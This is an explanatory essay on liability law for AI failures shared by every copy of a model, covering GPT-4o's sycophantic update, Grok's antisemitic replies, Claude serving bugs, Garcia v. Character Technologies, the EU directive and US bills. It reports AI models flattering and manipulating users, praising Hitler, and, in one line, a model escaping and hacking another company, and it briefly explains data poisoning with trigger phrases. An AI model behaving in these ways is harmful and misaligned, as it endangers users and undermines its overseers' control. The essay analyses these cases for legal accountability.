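# Liability law for AI failures shared by every copy of a model

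## How one failure reaches every copy, and the liability rules it meets

Liability law decides who pays when somebody gets hurt. For example, it determines whether a company owes anything to the family of a user whom its chatbot encouraged to commit suicide. Courts worked out most of the rules long before chatbots existed, in cases about careless drivers and badly built trucks. An AI model's *developer*, the company that trains and releases it, runs the model as many identical copies. A *model-wide failure* is a harmful tendency present in every copy of a model version because it comes from weights, instructions or code that the copies share. One decision during training can therefore injure many people in the same way.

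### Weights, copies and versions

A model is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs, as Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a chatbot, the input is the conversation so far, and the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Training sets the values of the billions of numbers in the function, called *weights*, which are then saved as a file. The developer loads that file onto thousands of machines, and each user message goes to one of them. Machines with the same file run copies of the same *version* of the model. An update to the weights replaces the file.

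Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same question, and so can a single copy asked twice, because the program that runs the model normally draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list this instability among the known weaknesses of language models. But the copies share the same probabilities, so a flaw in those probabilities affects every copy, even though their individual answers may differ.

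Driverless cars can also have a fault without displaying it. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 cars because their software might slow for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. In its recall report, on file at NHTSA (2026), Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Waymo had earlier recalled 3,067 cars whose software could drive them past stopped school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). All the cars had the fault, but few of their trips can have involved a stopped school bus. Waymo had updated every car more than three weeks before the regulator announced that recall.

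A failure's *failure rate* is the share of relevant uses in which it occurs. For a chatbot, this rate depends on the model's inputs as well as its weights. Developers write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the user's words in every conversation, and can change it without retraining the model. Software around the model controls what else it receives, such as notes from earlier chats. A *deployer*, a business that builds the model into its own product or service, often adds instructions that reach only its own customers.

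### A failure in the weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company conceded that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

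OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, its engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, while others measure whether users like the answer, and the balance among them shapes the model's final behaviour. Because every copy of the updated model has the same weights, a training decision affects all of its users.

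The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs data probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

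Before the launch, scores on the standard test sets looked fine. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it, but sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, tends to please users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test that measured it. Its staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's *behaviour specification* (a developer's written description of how its model should behave), explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

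The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

How many people met the sycophantic version is unclear, because OpenAI gave only the size of ChatGPT's whole audience at the time, 500 million people a week. The update was out for about five days, and not everyone in that audience will have used ChatGPT in those days or chosen GPT-4o, so the figure is better read as a ceiling than as a count. A tenth of it would still be 50 million people. (The lawsuits over GPT-4o, which began that August, concern a longer stretch of the model's life than these few days.)

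Restoring an old version works only if the old version is free of the fault, and a tendency in the weights can pass from one version to the next. Starting with GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The remaining third appeared in conversations where the user had not chosen Nerdy, because reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a behaviour stays within the setting that produced it, as OpenAI explained in a passage quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.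 GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a stopgap, which was an instruction in the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, not to mention the creatures. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, which lets users bring the goblins back because the tendency is still in the weights.

### Failures in shared instructions or code

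Every copy of a model can also fail at once without any change to its weights. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed code upstream of the version of its chatbot Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The change restored a set of discarded instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI found the responsible lines through experiments, including *ablation*, which means removing parts and observing what changes.

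A milder case in spring 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the layers more clearly. Users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. None of them affected the API, the channel through which other businesses send requests to the models, so the same weights worked normally through the API while performing badly in Claude Code.

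On 4 March Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to cut waiting times, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the line. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

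### Faults in serving

*Serving* is the work of running a model on machines and routing each request to one of them. A serving fault may affect only some requests, in which case it is not model-wide. Claude had three such faults in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server and, at its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted the output of servers with one type of chip. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes one of the bugs as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests over a month. Because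 the symptoms and rates differed across platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

A serving fault is easy to confuse with a model-wide failure that rarely shows. The Claude Code bug was in every copy of that release, and any user could trigger it by leaving a session idle for an hour, though most sessions never showed it. With the misconfigured servers, two people could send the same message to the same model at the same moment and get one sound answer and one corrupted one, depending on which machine each message reached. The difference matters because product law treats a fault in a few units differently from a fault in all of them.

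### Human error and expected harm

The standard examples of wrongful injury involve one person's mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the examples of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Neither mistake makes the next driver or surgeon more likely to repeat it. People do share bad habits, and a medical school can teach a whole class the wrong dose, but the graduates of any school differ from each other more than two copies of a model do.

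For any activity, the harm to expect over a given period is

H = N × p × L

where N is the number of uses, p the chance that a single use injures someone, and L the average loss per injury. For a model-wide failure, p is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that injure anyone. That share may be tiny, since most people who get a fawning reply come to no harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million relevant uses a week, a failure rate of 1%, and one injury for every 100,000 failures. Then p is one in ten million, and the chatbot injures ten people a week. At an average loss of $500,000 per injury, H is $5 million a week for as long as the version stays in service. A human adviser with the same p who saw 50 people a week would injure someone about once in 4,000 years.

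By the same numbers, a developer that tests 10,000 conversations before release should expect about 100 failures but an average of only 0.001 injuries, so almost certainly none. A hundred failures are enough to notice if someone is looking for that kind of failure, but nobody had a test that looked for it in GPT-4o.

H is an average, so it doesn't show that copies, unlike people, all have the same faults at once. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of some dangerous habit. About ten will have it, and it would be very unusual for more than twenty to. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing an equivalent fault. The average is still ten dangerous cars, but there is a 99% chance that none are dangerous and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

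### Negligence, strict liability and the three defects

A *tort* is an act or omission that causes a harm for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so it varies from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes summaries of these rules called *Restatements*. Courts rely on them heavily but do not have to follow them. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the Institute's newer Restatement on product liability, though it acknowledged that some of that Restatement's principles had informed its decision.

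*Negligence* is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have foreseen harm of that sort. A negligence claim over a model focuses on the developer's conduct, such as what it tested and why it went ahead with a launch. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and much of the harm a chatbot can do is of those two kinds.

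*Strict liability* is liability without proof of carelessness. Its most prominent form is the liability of commercial sellers for defective products. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, applies even to a seller that "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted it, according to CALI's law-school casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. One common justification is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured customer can. The claimant must still show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury. The meaning of "defective" was long disputed, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998, addressed the dispute by dividing defects into three categories.

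A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its intended design. In a Texas case that CALI reprints, a builder lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup. He said this happened because a faulty part let the rear axle come loose, while Ford said the crash tore the axle loose. If the builder was right, his truck departed from Ford's design, and the next truck off the line probably didn't have the same fault.

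A *design defect* is a danger in the intended design, so every unit has it. Lumen Learning's *What Is Tort Law?* gives the example of Stanley's recall of 2.6 million insulated cups, all made as intended, over a problem with the lid. Under the Third Restatement, the claimant must identify a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a feasible, safer design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Courts commonly compare the harm the alternative would prevent with what it would cost.

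*Failure to warn* means that instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk are missing or inadequate. VCU Pressbooks' *Product Liability* gives the example of a ladder. Even if the ladder is well made, its maker may be liable if it knew or should have known that the ladder would be dangerous without a warning.

Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The other two depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, and Gabison and Xian note that a design-defect inquiry can look much like a negligence inquiry. A model-wide failure resembles the cups' design defect because it is in every copy. But the April version of GPT-4o also resembles the truck, which had a manufacturing defect, because OpenAI's own specification discouraged sycophancy.

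A claimant who wins receives *compensatory damages*, which are meant to make up for the loss and can include money for pain and suffering. If everyone injured by a failure sued and recovered in full, the developer would pay H on average. A court may add *punitive damages* to punish particularly egregious conduct, though statutes and the Constitution limit the amount.

The law is unsettled on whether product liability rules apply to AI developers. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to them under existing law, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

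## Whether a model is a product, and who answers for it

Strict liability may apply to a model that counts as a product, but if the model counts as a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) traces the difference to judges' reluctance to apply strict liability to physicians, accountants, architects and others who sell their own judgment. A chatbot fits neither category as described by a California court that Sharkey quotes, which called a product a physical article with a measurable defect and a service human performance, which courts judge by what was reasonable in the circumstances.

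Whether a model counts as a product also affects whom a claimant can sue. Under product law, as Ramakrishnan notes, a claimant can sue every business in the chain that distributed a defective product, while negligence law covers only those who were careless. The jury would also focus on different evidence for each claim, even over a design defect, where the product inquiry resembles a negligence one. In a suit over the sycophantic GPT-4o, the central evidence of negligence would be OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' unease, while a product claim would center on how that version compared with a safer one.

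### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took up the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major injury suit over a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots, or "Characters", that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and up. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his basketball team. His therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging with one of the Characters.

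Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Florida courts follow section 402A of the Second Restatement, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example in a suit claiming that a video game had inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the Lyft driver who hit him. He claimed that a defect in the app had caused his injury, rather than any ideas or words expressed in it.

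Judge Anne Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent material, and its Characters had human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

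The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the Characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that the output is speech and that a final ruling otherwise would deter the development of such tools.

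A motion to dismiss tests only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would support a claim. Conway therefore heard no evidence. Goldman observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she could not consider what Google had done about its employees' concerns after 2021. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. No jury will decide those questions in this case, because the parties settled. A later order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) records that they gave notice of the settlement on 7 January 2026 and that the court closed the case. The case leaves one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

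Garcia's suit would have survived even if Conway had called the app a service, because she also let the negligence claim proceed. She reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

### When the defect is what the model says

Conway's line between ideas and design choices is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the app whatever the Characters say. It is much harder to apply to the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose fault lay in what it told people. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a neighbour is spying on him, that version tells him he is right, and he attacks the neighbour. Although the same reply led to the attack either way, the neighbour's product claim fails if he complains about the reply, which is an idea, but may go ahead if he complains about the reward signal that made the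 model too agreeable, which is a design choice.

Conway's list of design features supports the second way of putting it. The Characters' mannerisms included "Uhm" and "Heh", and although these are words, she treated the habit of producing them as design. On that reading, a claimant should base the claim on a tendency that runs through many conversations, such as a model-wide failure. The claimant should identify the training decision behind that tendency and present the harmful reply as one instance of it.

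But a magazine's editorial policy also produces a steady tendency, and courts have rejected product claims over magazine articles. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which Sharkey discusses, the claimants became severely ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The court rejected their product claim because the book's contents were thought and expression. Courts had earlier treated aeronautical charts as products because a chart presents technical data for direct use. Someone has already ended up in hospital because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and it isn't obvious whether the system's answer was more like the book or the chart.

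An editor chooses a magazine's articles, but nobody at OpenAI chose flattery as a message, and the company's own behaviour specification discouraged it. OpenAI would therefore find it awkward to defend the flattery as its own expression. It could still invoke its users' right to receive the replies, as Character Technologies did. If a higher court accepts that argument, calling the model a product won't save the claim, because the constitutional defence applies to product liability as well as negligence.

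Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Social networks can usually use it to defeat suits over users' posts. It fits a chatbot's replies poorly, because the developer's own model composes them and the statute counts anyone who helps create or develop information as a provider of it. The defence would be stronger where a model only repeats a web page, and it might cover the descriptions that users write for some Characters on Character.AI. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and the product question.

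### Mass production and its limits

Sharkey wants courts to stop worrying about whether software is tangible and to let a product claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave, widespread harm. Product law has developed this way before. Courts first let injured people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with when cars arrived, and they adopted strict liability after mass production had replaced handicraft. A mass producer can test its goods, track their failures and spread the cost of injuries through its prices, while its customers can rarely prove what went wrong in the factory. The Third Restatement lets courts consider such reasons when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. One federal court held that scuba classes were not products, partly because the company marketed them to a small group of customers. Another held that navigation charts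 were products because they were mass-produced and reached the user without individual tailoring.

Sharkey considers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini close to the charts because every user starts from the same code, and considers an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents closer to a service. This test suits model-wide failures well. It also helps to answer a California state court, which refused to treat social media platforms as products because users did not experience the common algorithm uniformly. Chatbot users also have different conversations, but a fault in the weights is in the part they share. The law-firm agent is less clear-cut than Sharkey suggests, though. Fine-tuning adapts the weights for one customer, but the agent may keep a fault from the base model, which is mass-produced in the same way as a fault in ChatGPT.

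Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products but points out that much would remain outside product law, which covers only harm from products that someone sells or distributes. Negligence law can reach all of the following cases. If an employee steals a careless developer's model weights and uses them to kill people, the developer has distributed nothing. The same is true if the developer gives a private copy to an outside tester without proper checks, and a criminal on the tester's staff takes it. Publishing weights for anyone to download may count as commercial distribution if the developer hopes to profit indirectly, but almost certainly does not otherwise. Product law also excludes a model that the developer uses only inside its own business, even if the model deals with the public. Ramakrishnan imagines one that sells chatbot subscriptions on message boards and, during a sale,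 encourages a man's delusions about his brother, whom the man then attacks.

Ramakrishnan notes that one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Courts could extend product law to cover such cases, but doing so would have side effects. If giving weights away without a commercial motive counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on them could be liable, along with the model's developer, for a defect in the model.

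Ramakrishnan also worries that product law draws jurors' attention to the finished product and away from how the developer tested and guarded it. That is a reason to keep negligence claims available, and a claimant can bring both negligence and product claims, as Garcia did. Despite its gaps in scope, product law can cover an ordinary public chatbot, the subject of most current suits. But because of those gaps, it can only supplement negligence, which Ramakrishnan would strengthen with a rule for inferring carelessness from a model's malfunction.

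### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not at fault. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it to include that day.

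A directive takes effect through national law, which member states must have in place by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts there must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

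Models released before the deadline stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters or increases the danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. An update that made an older model unexpectedly sycophantic could well qualify.

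The European Union's product liability directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for money or personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a business builds free software from a non-commercial author into its own product, an injured person can sue the business but not the author. The directive describes open-source software in terms of source code and does not mention model weights, so it is unclear how courts will treat publicly downloadable weights with a restrictive licence.

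The directive seems to close one of the gaps Ramakrishnan found in American law. It defines "manufacturer" to include a company that develops a product for its own use, and it covers the first business use of a product in the EU as well as sales. It could therefore cover a model that a developer runs only for its own staff in Dublin, but probably not one used only in its San Francisco offices.

Under the directive, information such as the contents of e-books and media files is not a product, so the difficulty in *Garcia* also arises in Europe. A person hurt by a chatbot's bad advice would argue that the software caused the damage by running, and the developer would reply that the advice was information. The claimant could cite one of the directive's recitals (explanatory notes), under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm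 from that behaviour.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What the public may expect depends partly on foreseeable misuse, including the behaviour of children. A warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A better version released later does not by itself prove the earlier one defective, so OpenAI's withdrawal of an update would be relevant but not decisive.

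Another recital, written with products such as life-sustaining medical devices in mind, would let a court find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a model version are more alike than pacemakers from the same series. If courts apply the recital to software, a second claimant injured by the same version would not need to prove the defect again, but would still have to show that it caused their injury.

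Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim. A freelance programmer who lost client files because of a faulty coding model would have to claim under contract or negligence law instead.

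The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

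Courts also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or malfunctions obviously, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Grok's praise of Hitler was arguably just as obvious a malfunction, but a fawning reply is not. Claimants in cases like that are helped more by the rule that if complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, they need only show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the harm. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

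A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. But a developer that can still update a model still controls it, so it remains liable for defects that its updates introduce. It is also liable if it fails to supply security updates needed to keep the product safe, although the directive creates no general duty to issue updates.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while they controlled the product. A developer that hosts its model controls it for as long as the service runs, so the defence weakens as researchers learn more. OpenAI could hardly have used this defence for sycophancy, which its staff had discussed before the launch. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular types of product. Liability generally lasts ten years from the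 product's release, and a substantial modification starts a new period. Manufacturers cannot exclude liability by contract, and member states cannot cap it in national law.

### American bills and California's statute

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate that September, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for selling it in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The bill does not define "defective condition", so courts would have to decide how much the strict claim adds to the claim for careless design, which normally requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

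The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, training, testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a tendency the developer did not want would still be part of the design. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, which makes it broader than the EU directive or ordinary negligence law. It would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even over an earlier injury, which may raise due process problems, according to a summary in the National Law Review. States could keep stronger protections. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

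California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is much narrower. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed it in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute creates no new claim and does not settle whether a model is a product.

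AB 316 may also have removed a defence that developers seldom use. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some had tried to blame the AI system, but Ramakrishnan found no case over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer argued that it could not have predicted or prevented that behaviour. Developers had argued in every case that they took reasonable precautions, and AB 316 does not bar that argument.

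Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from civil suits over its model's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publicly document the model's design and limits. The professional would bear the loss from a fault in weights that only the developer can change. Section 230 is the existing federal statute closest to such a shield.

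### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

A company might license a developer's model, add a few instructions and sell the result as a coaching app under its own name. If the app encourages a customer's delusions because of a fault in the model's weights, the customer can try to sue both the company and the developer.

Under American product law, the model would be a component of the app. Under the Florida rule set out in *Garcia*, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the model and supplied cloud services suited to Character Technologies'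 specific needs. She said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that licenses its weights to a deployer is much more closely connected to the final product than that.

Under the EU directive, the coaching company counts as a manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name, and the developer is liable as the maker of a defective component. The customer can recover the full amount from either company, and the two then divide it between themselves. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product becomes liable as a manufacturer unless it proves that the harm came from a part it did not affect.

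The AI LEAD Act would direct the claim at the developer. If the coaching company had not substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, the court would have to dismiss the company from the case on request, as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement from the developer.

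If the weights are sound but the coaching company has told the model never to contradict a customer, the fault affects only that company's app, and the company can remove it by deleting that instruction. Sharkey would put liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can most easily prevent the harm, here the deployer. The EU directive gives much the same result, since a model that follows a bad instruction is not necessarily defective. The AI LEAD Act handles the case less well, because an instruction counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it, and developers expect their customers to write instructions. A merely careless deployer could therefore escape the federal claim, and the customer would have to sue under state negligence law.

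For a fault in the weights, Sharkey's test usually points to the developer, because it can correct every copy at once, while each deployer can only work around the fault or stop using the model. But a deployer may know something the developer does not. If the coaching company's customers are mostly teenagers, the company is better placed to notice that a model tolerable for adults is dangerous for them.

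## Manufacturing defects and malfunctions

Section 2(a) of the Third Restatement contains the strict rule for manufacturing defects, which covers any departure from a product's intended design, however much care the manufacturer took. In the Texas truck case, the builder only had to convince a jury that his axle differed from Ford's design and that the difference caused the crash.

The same comparison usually doesn't help a claimant when the product is a model. A developer chooses one file of weights to release, and computers copy files almost perfectly. The developer can check a copy by computing its *checksum*, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. If a chatbot encourages a diabetic to stop taking insulin, its weights match the file the developer meant to release, and any other copy was just as likely to do the same. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that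 such misbehaviour is a manufacturing defect, which lawyers generally understand as a flaw in one item's construction rather than in a whole product line.

Section 2(a) requires a product to depart from its design, but units need not differ from one another. If a supplier sends a drug maker a contaminated ingredient, every bottle in the batch departs from the formula in the same way. Similarly, a manufacturing defect in a model can affect every copy or only a few.

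### Faults in some copies

The simplest manufacturing defect is a corrupted file. If a disk error changes some of the weights on one machine, that machine's copy of the model will differ from the design, and the checksum will show the difference.

Faulty serving is a more realistic source of injuries. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the serving bugs that affected Claude in August and September of that year. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that would accept much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Users sent to the wrong server also tended to stay on it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's cloud platform the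 share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never rose above 0.18%.

From 25 August, the misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Some English answers therefore contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had syntax errors. The compiler error was subtler. Different parts of the program did arithmetic at different levels of precision, so they could rank different words as the most likely to come next, and sometimes the most likely word was excluded from the choices. The missing word could be "not" in an answer about whether to take two drugs together.

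All of this fits section 2(a) well. Anthropic holds its different types of hardware to "strict equivalence standards", so that users get the same quality whichever hardware is used. Those standards describe the intended design, and the faulty servers departed from it. Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that its tests had missed the bugs, because care is no defence to this kind of claim. Most users would still have had no claim under product law, which generally does not cover purely financial losses such as bad code and wasted time.

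A user with a physical injury would have trouble proving the fault. An engineer can examine a broken axle years later, but the compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it could not reproduce the bug there, and its privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. The injured user might have a copy of the bad answer but would need the developer's records to learn which server produced it.

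### Faults in the whole batch

An error during training can also spoil every copy of a model. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training an early model, GPT-2, to write text that people would rate highly, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the program rewarded the model for producing it, and by the end of the run the model wrote nothing else. If OpenAI had sold that model, every copy would have departed from the intended design in the same way. In the sycophantic GPT-4o, by contrast, the reward signals worked as the engineers had set them up, and the problem was what they had chosen to reward.

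*Data poisoning* means planting material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. If a developer licenses a collection of medical articles that somebody has tampered with, the case is very like that of the contaminated ingredient, and the developer would be strictly liable even though it was itself a victim. If the developer instead planned to train on whatever its software could collect from the web, and the software collected the planted articles, then the developer got the data it planned to get. The claimant would do better to bring a design claim, arguing that the plan was a bad one.

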